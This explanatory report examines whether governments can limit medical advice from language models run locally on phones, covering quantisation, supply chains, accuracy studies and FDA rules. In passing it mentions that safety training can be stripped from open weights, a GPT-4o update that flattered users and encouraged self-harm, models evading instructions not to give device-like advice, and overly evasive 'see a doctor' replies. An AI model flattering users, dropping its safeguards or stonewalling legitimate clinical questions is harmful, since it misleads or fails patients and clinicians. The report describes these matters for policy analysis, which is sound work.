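# Can governments enforce restrictions on medical advice from locally run language models?

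## How does a language model run on a phone?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are language models that most people use over the internet. The model runs on a company's servers, and the phone only displays the reply. Over the past few years, developers have also built models small enough to run on the phone itself. A model that runs entirely on the user's own phone or computer is called a local model. Someone can ask a local model about a rash, a dose or a drug with the phone in flight mode, and no company sees the question or can change the answer.

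Governments restrict medical products and decide who may practise medicine. They mostly enforce those rules through people and organisations they can contact, such as manufacturers, clinics and licensed doctors. None of these takes part in a conversation with a local model, but someone built the model, published it, and supplied the app and the phone. Whether a government can enforce limits on medical advice from a local model therefore depends a good deal on how the model got onto the phone.

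### A file of numbers and an app to run it

The download is mostly one large file of numbers, the model's weights. The developer's computers adjust these numbers many times during training, and the final values determine how the model responds to an input.

The file needs an app to load it into the phone's memory and do the arithmetic. The app first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines them with the weights in a long calculation that gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. It picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next one. Tether's technical report *QVAC MedPsy* describes a medical model for phones built on Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the report, Qwen3-4B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and uses 36 layers of calculation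 for each token of the answer.

Phones run language models slowly, but fast enough to be usable. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 5 to 15 tokens a second on modern smartphones for compressed models with fewer than 4 billion weights. At that rate, a 900-token answer, which is about the average for Tether's larger medical model, would take one to three minutes.

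Google's AI Edge Gallery app runs the company's Gemma 4 model on a phone without an internet connection. Android Authority's *Google Gemma 4 in your pocket* (2026) reported in April that the app was available in both Google's and Apple's app stores. Google also publishes the app's source code, so other programmers can build their own versions.

All of this depends on the developer having published the weights. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, and customers send questions to those servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such models are usually not fully open source, because developers tend to keep the training data and code private. They also stress that release is irreversible, which matters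 more for enforcement. A host, meaning a website or service such as Hugging Face from which people download model files, can take a file down. This is a real obstacle for casual users, but it doesn't remove the copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere.

### Why four billion weights fit in a phone

Tether, a company best known for its dollar-pegged cryptocurrency, has designed a free, text-only model to answer medical questions on the user's own device. *Meet MedPsy* introduces the model in two sizes, one with 1.7 billion weights for ordinary phones and one with 4 billion ("4B") for high-end phones and laptops.

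Memory is the main constraint, because the app has to hold the whole model in memory while the model runs. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with four billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes (GB). Phones typically have between 6 and 12 GB of memory in total, according to Bandara and colleagues, and the operating system needs some of it.

Quantisation gets around this. It means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits in a phone's memory at some cost in accuracy. With 4 bits a weight can take only 16 different values instead of 65,536, and the sum becomes:

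4 billion weights × 4 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 GB

The real files are somewhat larger. Tether recommends a 4-bit file of 2.72 GB for the 4B model and offers another of 2.60 GB. They are larger partly because "4B" is a rounded figure. The full 16-bit version takes up 8.83 GB, or about 4.4 billion stored numbers. A 4-bit file also stores scaling factors, which convert the short numbers back into usable weights, and keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. The recommended file therefore averages just under 5 bits per number.

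Accuracy falls slightly at first and then steeply as the file shrinks. On Tether's combined score, which runs from 0 to 100, the recommended file scored 0.81 points lower than the full model. The smallest file, at 1.84 GB, scored 5.56 points lower, and the equivalent file for the 1.7-billion-weight model lost more than 12 points. Tether advises against using any 3-bit version of the smaller model for medical purposes but still publishes them.

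In *Medicine on the Edge*, Nissen, Zagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much memory Apple's operating system lets a single app use before shutting it down. An iPhone 13 with 4 GB allowed 2.25 GB, too little for the 4B file. An iPhone 12 Pro, a year older but with 6 GB, allowed 3.94 GB and ran a 2.36 GB model with 3.8 billion weights. The phones with 8 GB ran every model in the study, including several medical ones with 8 billion weights. Many people already own a phone that can run such models, so a government cannot count on scarce or specialised hardware to limit their spread.

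### The parties between the model and the user

Developers make most medical models by fine-tuning an existing general-purpose model, which means training it further on medical material. This costs far less than building the original. Tether says its final recipe took about 8,250 hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip, or the same total spread over many chips. A much larger model used around 8,000 of those hours to write the practice answers, and the training itself took only about 250. Failed runs and experiments brought the whole project to roughly 30,000 hours, which a modest company or a well-funded university laboratory could still afford.

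By the time someone asks a question, then, several separate parties have had a hand in the answer.

| Party | What it does | In the case of MedPsy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Trains the general-purpose model and publishes its weights | Alibaba, with Qwen3 |
| Fine-tuner | Trains that model further on medical material and publishes the result | Tether |
| Host | Stores the files and offers them for download | Hugging Face |
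| App maker | Writes the program that loads and runs the file | Any developer using Tether's software kit or the free llama.cpp program |
| App store | Distributes the app | Apple's App Store or Google Play |
| Phone maker | Supplies the device on which everything runs | Apple, Samsung and others |
| User | Chooses the app and the file, and asks the question | Anyone |

Real supply chains are messier than this. *MedPsy-4B MLX 4-bit* is a copy of Tether's model that Irfanuruchi converted for Apple's chips, and Tether's licence lets anyone do the same. Some chains are much shorter. Google developed Gemma 4, wrote the app for it, runs one of the two main app stores and sells its own phones. Laptop users don't need an app store, because they can install the program directly. A government can make some of these parties do much more than others, and some are outside its territory.

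### One question, asked of a cloud chatbot and a local model

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore back and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. (The two together raise the risk of serious bleeding.)

When someone asks a cloud chatbot a question, it travels to the provider's servers, usually tied to an account. One filter may screen the question before the model processes it, and another may check the answer before it is sent back. The provider can also keep records of these exchanges and search them for dangerous mistakes. If it finds that the chatbot handles blood thinners badly, it can correct the fault for every user at once. For example, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version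 after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

If the same person asks a local model, the phone produces the answer using its own chip and memory, so no provider logs the exchange. Eleven days after Tether posted its technical report on Hugging Face, the page there for QVAC, Tether's local-AI project, showed about 1,730 downloads of the compressed 4B files. Nobody can count how many questions people then asked or how many of the answers were wrong.

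Running a model locally also removes the provider's filters. An app maker can add its own, but they no longer apply if the user opens the same file in a different app. There is no age check either, because the user needs no account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that once weights are public, other people can remove the safety training that leads a model to refuse some requests.

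When researchers discover a new drug interaction, a cloud provider can add a warning to its service, but a model on a phone stays the same until the user installs a new version. Tether can publish a corrected version of MedPsy but cannot make anyone install it. If Tether stops offering MedPsy, the copies already on phones will still answer questions about drugs such as warfarin.

Many users would count some of these losses as benefits. Bandara and colleagues built their psychiatric app to run on the phone because soldiers, among others, avoid mental health care when they fear that a commanding officer might see the record. Cloud providers can promise confidentiality by contract, but users don't need that promise if their conversations never leave the phone. An app with a local model can still send conversations to a server, however, and Tether's *QVAC Psy*, a page of questions and answers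 about the models, leaves it to app developers to make sure that the whole product protects privacy.

### The model, the product and the claims

A government that wants to limit medical advice from local models could restrict the model itself (the file of weights), a product built on it, or a company's claims about what that product is for. A company turns a model into a product by adding an interface, background instructions and perhaps a symptom questionnaire, then offering the result to the public under a name.

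Tether describes the same MedPsy file in different ways. In its answers to common questions, it calls its models starting points for applications that other developers build, and says those developers should validate and monitor the models before putting them into use. This implies that someone else makes the product. But in its technical report Tether promises "clinical-grade AI on smartphones", and on its introductory page it recommends the model for everyday medical questions, then warns that the model is for research and education, is no substitute for a doctor, and must never be used in an emergency.

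Legal questions often depend on the exact wording. In US law, a medical device is a product, including software, intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and other countries use similar definitions. Whether a product is a medical device therefore depends on its intended use, which is the purpose for which its maker offers it. Regulators judge this mainly by the maker's claims and the product's design. Unlicensed practice is a separate matter and means giving medical care, or claiming to be licensed to give it, without the licence that the state requires.

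A rule that depends on intended use would cover an app sold as a symptom checker, but could easily miss a general-purpose app that gives the same advice. For example, Google presents AI Edge Gallery as a showcase for AI that runs on the device, and the uses Android Authority mentions are coding and summarising documents, but anyone can type the warfarin question into it.

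## How good is a phone's medical advice?

The value of a rule against medical advice from local models depends on how well those models answer questions like the one about warfarin. The rule would prevent injuries if the answers are often wrong, but if they are mostly right, it would take useful advice away from people, including some with no doctor nearby and no internet connection. Many people want this kind of advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a cloud service, in January 2026, and within weeks the company said that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

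Most evidence on quality comes from exam questions and written cases, because researchers can easily test models on thousands of them. Studies in which ordinary people use a chatbot are rarer and show much worse results.

### MedPsy's test scores

When Tether released MedPsy in May 2026, it published results on seven sets of closed questions, which have a fixed correct answer. MedPsy's 4B model averaged 70.54 out of 100, slightly above the 69.95 of MedGemma 27B, a Google medical model with nearly seven times as many weights. The 1.7B model averaged 62.62, compared with the 51.20 that Tether reports for a 4B version of MedGemma.

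MedPsy-4B beat the larger MedGemma 27B on average, as Tether says, but only by 0.59 points, and it trailed on four of the seven question sets. Most of its lead comes from MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, where it scored 30.61 against 25.18. The two models are roughly level, which is striking for one that fits on a phone, but both get most of the hardest questions wrong.

OpenAI's HealthBench test is closer to what users do than exam questions, which give the model a tidy case and usually a list of answers. The model writes a free-text reply to a health conversation, and a second language model grades the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. For the warfarin question, one criterion might be that the reply warns about bleeding. Replies gain points for including what they should and lose points for including what they shouldn't. The score is the net total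 as a share of the points available, so it can be negative. Tether reports HealthBench scores of 74 for MedPsy-4B and 65 for MedGemma 27B. On a harder subset called HealthBench Hard, it reports 58 for MedPsy-4B and 42 for MedGemma 27B.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) compared five candidate judges with doctors on 6,853 marking decisions. The doctors marked 77% of the criteria as met. OpenAI's GPT-5 was much stricter, with a figure nearly 19 points lower. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came within 4 points of the doctors, and some other large open models were more lenient than the doctors. Tether doesn't name its judge in the announcement. Unless it used the same one as OpenAI, its score of 74 can't be compared with the scores OpenAI publishes for its own models, because a stricter or more lenient judge could explain the whole difference. The comparison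 with MedGemma is safer if the same judge marked both models.

HealthBench scores also reveal little about dangerous mistakes. Ren scored three models, each with three sets of instructions. The more capable models earned more points for completeness, but the points lost for bad content hardly changed across the nine combinations. On a separate set of cases, one of those models gave dangerous answers far more often than the others.

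### Larger models on a laptop

*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested bigger open-weight models on 207 case reports from Eurorad, a library of radiology cases. For each case, the model received the patient's history, a written description of the scans and a list of possible diagnoses, and had to pick the right one. The researchers chose cases published after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised the answers.

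| Model | Correct diagnoses | Memory for the model | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.3% | About 4.5 GB at 4 bits a weight | A high-end phone, or a laptop |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.7% | 16 GB | A well-equipped laptop or desktop |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.1% | 80 GB | A server or an expensive workstation |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.5% | About 15.5 GB at 4 bits a weight | A powerful laptop or workstation |
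| GPT-5.1 | 89.4% | Not public | OpenAI's servers |

With only 207 cases, a gap of a few points could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma 4 31B is 81.1% to 90.5%, which overlaps heavily with GPT-5.1's. Qwen3.5 9B is more clearly behind, with an interval of 70.1% to 81.6%. Someone with a good computer can get close to the accuracy of a leading cloud model from late 2025, at least on this task. Fine-tuning narrows the gap further, raising gpt-oss-20b from 80.7% to 86.5%.

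Phone users are worse off because the 9B model would barely fit on even an expensive phone. It is slightly larger than the 8-billion-weight models that Nissen and colleagues ran on iPhones with 8 GB of memory. Ordinary phones can run only models less than half the size of the 9B model, and Munim and colleagues didn't test any of those.

Choosing a diagnosis from a list is also much easier than advising a worried person. In the Eurorad cases, someone had already examined and scanned the patient, a specialist had described the images, and the right answer was on the list. A person with a sore back has none of this and mainly wants to know what to do. In a separate set of eye cases, the models were worse at questions about managing the condition than at diagnosing it. Qwen3.5 9B answered 82.1% of the diagnosis questions correctly but 64.8% of the management questions, while GPT-5.1 dropped from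 87.2% to 72.5%.

### Two assistants for places with poor internet

MAM-AI, the system that Ren evaluated, is an Android app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where clinics often lack a reliable connection. When a nurse types a question, the app searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents stored on the device. It passes the three best matches to a 4B version of Google's Gemma 4, which writes an answer with citations. The whole process took about 43 seconds on the main processor of a high-end tablet. Ren had planned to test the app with nurse-midwives, but a funding delay prevented this, so all the results come from written cases.

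With its original instructions, the model gave evasive answers such as "see a doctor" in about a third of 312 cases from Kenya. Without changing the weights, Ren rewrote the instructions to tell the model that it was addressing a clinician and should give first-line treatment, including standard drugs and doses, before suggesting a referral. Evasive answers fell to 3%. The share of expected key facts in the answers doubled, but only from 14% to 28%, and the share of potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. An app maker, or a user whose app allows it, can therefore make a model give medical advice much more freely by editing a page of text.

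The choice of model mattered more for safety. Gemma 3n, an earlier Google model of the same size, was more helpful than Gemma 4, but the judge flagged 4 of its 312 answers as dangerous under the original instructions and 11 under the new ones. One answer recommended about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for a syphilis patient. Another recommended ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, although that antibiotic can lead to brain damage in such babies. Gemma 4 had one flagged answer under the new instructions, which turned out to be standard first aid for choking. However, a second language model did this checking, and Ren says clinicians still need to confirm it.

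Larger models were both safer and more helpful. When Ren ran Gemma 4 without the guideline search, 26% of the 2B version's answers were harmful, compared with 16% for the 4B version and 6% to 9% for versions with 26 to 33 billion weights. Only the two smallest would fit on a phone. Compressing the 4B model to 4 bits made almost no difference.

In Nigeria, HelpMum has built an assistant for pregnant women, new mothers, carers and community health workers. It runs on the 2B version of Gemma 4. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, November 2026) reports that clinicians judged 147 of the assistant's 150 answers acceptable. On a Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory, its median time to answer nine test requests offline was 14 seconds per request.

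The 98% acceptance rate and Ren's 26% rate of harm, for a model of the same size and family, come from different kinds of questions. Ren's cases came from nurses who needed to treat a patient, while HelpMum's questions were about things like antenatal visits, nutrition and vaccination, and about a third involved no warning signs. HelpMum's own doctors also wrote the questions and the marking criteria. The reviewers' agreement on safety was only 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because one marked more harshly than the other two. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often a phone would mislead a member of the public.

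HelpMum's assistant can also look things up in a library of checked answers. The researchers compared its replies to 74 questions with and without the retrieved text, and found that the text improved only 11. Another 52 were about as good, four got worse, and seven were unclear. One user asked which records to keep for a mother and baby and got advice about diet, because the search had returned a medically sound but irrelevant passage on nutrition. On a simulated phone with 4 GB of memory, the operating system shut the model down before it could answer. Okenla and colleagues recruited no patients, so their study, like Ren's, cannot show whether anyone would be better off with the app.

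People who pick their own model from a host may do much worse than either project, because casual users have no easy way to tell a good model from a bad one. *Pocket RAG* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three very small models on 200 first-aid questions with four options each. Without any help, Qwen3 0.6B got 80.5% right, while the larger Llama3 1B got 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Adding a search of World Health Organization guidance raised the best result to 94.5%, but Llama3 1B still reached only 64%.

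### What happens when ordinary people use a chatbot

The best evidence on lay users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial at the University of Oxford by Bean, Payne and colleagues. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they suspected. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

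When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well as these people on the level of care and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

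The transcripts show why the advantage disappeared. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, about 26 points less on average than when they saw the whole scenario. Users often left something out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and that the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Someone taking warfarin could easily make the same mistake by asking whether ibuprofen is good for back pain without mentioning the blood thinner.

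Accuracy then fell by at least another 30 percentage points between the conversation and the user's final answer. A model typically suggested about two possible conditions. Only a third of these suggestions were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix this. It might help more if the model asked better questions and made a clear recommendation.

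Some of the errors were plainly the model's. In two conversations about a brain haemorrhage, GPT-4o told the first user to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Both had described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. That detail matters, but a doctor who heard the first description would have asked about it.

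The trial also casts doubt on the kind of scores Tether publishes. Bean and colleagues compared each model's marks on exam questions about the same conditions with the results of the people using it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their results did not reliably predict how real people would do.

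The trial's results may not hold for newer models or for people who are actually ill. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026, but the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. The participants were also acting out a script. Someone who is ill knows more about their own symptoms and has a stronger reason to persist, although they may also be frightened or confused.

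### Do chatbots miss emergencies?

The most worrying mistake is telling someone with an emergency that they can wait. In February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 scenarios and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 interactions. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases.

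The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the figure rested on four of the 60 scenarios, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Of the 33 answers counted as missed emergencies, 28 concerned asthma, and a doctor who reviewed the asthma case disagreed that it clearly needed an emergency department.

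They then gave the original 60 scenarios to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergencies, the models' advice was scored as not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt, which required a letter from A to D. The figure was 21% when the cases were in a patient's own words but the answer was still a letter, and 50% when the models could reply in prose instead. In every prose answer scored as not urgent enough, the model told the patient to get care the same day, often adding that they should go straight to an emergency department if a blood-sugar reading was high or their breathing got worse. The scoring counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

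This makes the original result much less alarming, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe in use. Most of the prose answers depended on information that the patient still had to supply or check, and the test ended after one message. A careful patient might take the reading and go to hospital, but participants in the Oxford trial often failed to pass on or act on important information, so advice that a doctor would approve of could still go wrong.

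Results for mental health crises are also mixed. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026), GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 emergencies, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. The three models judged the urgency correctly in only 42% to 46% of all 112 cases because they did badly on the less urgent ones. Mount Sinai's researchers found that ChatGPT Health's crisis-line alert, meant for users at risk of suicide, appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. A local model has no such alert unless the app maker builds one.

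### What remains untested on phones

None of these user trials or emergency tests measured how safely a phone-sized model advises the public. The closest to a local model in the Oxford trial was Llama 3, which has open weights, but participants used it through a server. Fraile Navarro and colleagues mention a study that ran some of the same emergency scenarios through small open-weight models, including a 4B version of Gemma 3, but it examined how the answer format affects a model's internal workings rather than how many people a phone would send to hospital in time. Tether warns against using MedPsy in an emergency, but someone in an emergency may never have read the warning. Tether has also checked the models only in English, which many of the people who could gain most from an offline model don't speak.

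These studies count wrong answers and poor choices in invented cases, not injuries. Some users will ignore bad advice or see a doctor anyway, while others will follow it and never connect the result with the chatbot. To study injuries from a local model's advice, researchers would have to recruit people and ask them to share their conversations.

The value of a phone's medical advice depends as much on what the user would otherwise consult as on the model's error rate. The Oxford participants could search the web, and most who did were no worse off without a chatbot. On that evidence, a rule that steered a British patient from a local model to the National Health Service website would do little harm. A nurse-midwife in Zanzibar with no signal may have only long printed guidelines, or nothing, to consult. A model that is much worse than a good website could still be an improvement there, but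 nobody has yet run a trial to test this.

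## What do governments restrict now?

The main rules on medical AI in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China apply to those who supply products or treat patients. None of them forbids people from asking a model on their own phone about their own symptoms. A person who asks MedPsy about warfarin breaks no law, but Tether or the app's maker might be breaking one, depending mostly on what they have told people the product is for.

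### When is a chatbot a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States through rules that bind makers and sellers but not patients. Companies that sell devices have to meet manufacturing requirements and report injuries, and they usually need the FDA's authorisation before selling a device that carries more than a low risk. When a company breaks these rules, the FDA normally starts with a warning letter. It can then ask a court to stop sales or seize the product. Prosecutors can seek up to a year in prison for a first offence, or up to three years if the seller meant to mislead.

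Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on its intended use, which companies try to settle with disclaimers. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it wrote that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that a disclaimer shouldn't be enough. The FDA can infer a maker's intent from any relevant source, including the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their symptoms. Martin and Peile argue that if it builds a health chatbot without anything to stop them, diagnosis is one of the intended uses.

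The FDA has not applied this reasoning to general chatbots. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that they remain outside the agency's oversight. Disclaimers therefore work partly because the FDA accepts them, and a later administration could be stricter without a change in the statute.

An obvious objection to Martin and Peile's argument is that people also use search engines to diagnose themselves. They answer that ChatGPT Health tailors its replies to medical records the user has uploaded, so the replies look like an application of medical knowledge to that person. This answer fits ChatGPT Health well, but it fits a general app such as Google's AI Edge Gallery less well. MedPsy falls somewhere between the two, because Tether describes it in conflicting ways. The legal definition of a device also covers components, so MedPsy might meet that definition even if someone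 else builds the finished app.

An app maker might try to stay outside the FDA's definition of a device by instructing the model not to give device-like advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether this works on GPT-4 and Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024; final version in *npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025). They wrote to each model as a clinician would, describing a case and asking for more advice as it developed. They gave the models one or more examples of answers that would keep software outside the definition, and ran every combination five times.

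Both models still gave device-like advice across a range of cases, especially in emergencies. Weissman described one example to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. For a likely cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which takes training.

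The study doesn't make Llama-3 a medical device, because that legal status depends on what the maker intends and not on the output alone. It also used simulated clinicians and two models that are now old. But it suggests that an app maker can't rely on background instructions to keep a product lawful. Ren's experiment with MAM-AI showed that such instructions change how often a local model gives direct advice, which is much easier than preventing that advice entirely.

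### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised two of the guidance documents that explain which software it regulates.

Clinical decision support software helps someone make a medical decision. In 2016, Congress took some of this software out of the definition of a medical device, on four conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must make its recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently check the reasons for them. Under the FDA's previous guidance, software that recommended one specific treatment generally counted as a device. The agency will now ease enforcement against software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing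 in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

The exemption does not cover apps aimed at patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software meant for patients or caregivers. MAM-AI might qualify for the exemption if someone offered it to nurses in the United States, since it cites the guidelines behind each answer, but it would not qualify if they offered it to pregnant women.

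The other document covers general wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the two categories of software that benefit from it, both limited to low-risk products. The first is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease, such as an app that encourages daily walks. It isn't a device. The second is software that links healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, such as an app that presents walking as a way to reduce the risk of heart disease. It may be a device, but the FDA uses its enforcement discretion not to regulate it as one. The question about warfarin and ibuprofen fits neither category, because it concerns the treatment of a disease.

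The changes to this document mostly help makers of watches and rings that estimate measurements such as blood pressure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA didn't specifically address AI products, and that developers are still unsure when a wellness chatbot becomes a device.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a document more relevant to chatbots, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes all language models. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some kind of AI, but none that used generative AI.

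The document is a discussion paper and changes no rules. The FDA leaves open whether it could carry out these ideas under its present powers or would need new ones.

Its starting point is a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity, which would look something like this for the person with the sore back:

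| Level of activity | What the software might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explain that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding |
| Action-directing | Tell the user to avoid ibuprofen and take a particular dose of something else |
| Action-taking, with a professional supervising | Prepare an order for another painkiller, which a pharmacist approves |
| Fully autonomous | Order the painkiller itself |

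A chatbot on a phone mostly works at the first two levels, and the boundary between them is blurred. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA sees a continuum, in which an answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. So a disclaimer that helps a company argue that its chatbot isn't a device might not help once the FDA has decided that it is one.

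Conversations make this harder, because a user can begin by asking what ibuprofen is and end up being told what dose to take. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to spot a bad answer.

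The FDA proposes testing these products in a way similar to how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the software on benchmarks covering medical knowledge, safe behaviour, communication and other areas. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real use, for example by running the software on past patients' questions or alongside a clinic without affecting anyone's care. Some products might need a full clinical study, but the FDA doesn't expect this of all of them.

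The Oxford trial supports the second step, because the models' exam scores poorly predicted how well their users did. However, the second step would heavily burden small developers. The FDA wants to assess the finished product that the user sees, as well as the model inside it. Tether's benchmark scores would therefore cover only part of the first step, and every company that built an app on MedPsy would have to test its own app.

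The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. For example, the maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly or have clinicians review a sample of real answers. Lenz doubts the agency would accept this tradeoff, because it has been reluctant to do so with other devices. Lenz also thinks the monitoring may require new legal powers.

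This kind of monitoring suits a cloud service much better than a local model. The maker of a local app could repeat the benchmarks, but clinicians could review real answers only if the app sent conversations to a server, and many people choose a local model to keep their conversations off servers. A local model is easier to regulate in one respect. The FDA worries that a product might change when an outside company updates the model behind it, which is less of a concern when the model is stored on the phone.

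The FDA also suggests a voluntary scheme for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. A developer such as Alibaba could give the FDA a confidential "master file" detailing its model's training data, known weaknesses and test results. A company that built a device on the model could then ask the FDA to consult the file, but wouldn't see it. This might particularly help companies that build on open-weight models, since they rarely see the training data. Filing a master file wouldn't authorise the model for medical use, and a developer with no interest in medical products would have little reason to file one.

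For local models, the biggest gap in the paper is that it doesn't specify which chatbots are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a critical threshold issue for developers. The FDA accepts that some or all of the generative AI now used in healthcare may fall outside its focus. According to Covington, formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

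### What people asked the FDA to do

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* summarised them, and the advice conflicted.

Business groups wanted clearer and narrower rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to decide whether software is a device before rating its risk, and to publish worked examples of where products fall on the grid. It warned that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing real risks. It also objected to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber argued that an app gathering information for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that tells the patient to change a dose today.

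That distinction is reasonable, but it helps local chatbots less than it might seem to. The same chatbot can do both, depending on what the user types, and no professional reviews its answers before the patient reads them.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

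Others want the FDA to disregard marketing altogether. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, a response to an earlier consultation, is based on research into how people use chatbots for emotional support. The institute found that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, and argued that this complicates the idea of intended use.

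A rule based on actual use would cover models that people use for medical advice despite a disclaimer. But it would be the hardest rule to apply to a local model, because neither the developer nor the FDA could see how people were using it.

### State bans on AI therapy

American states license doctors and therapists, so their rules concern who may treat people rather than which products a company may sell. Several states have extended those rules to chatbots that offer therapy.

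Counts of the states with laws on AI therapy chatbots differ. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Two weeks earlier, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) had counted six, leaving out Colorado and Maine and including Utah. Moen, writing for the maker of a wellbeing app, listed all laws aimed at mental health chatbots that were available from an official source. Utah's law requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI and limits what the company can do with users' data, but it isn't a ban.

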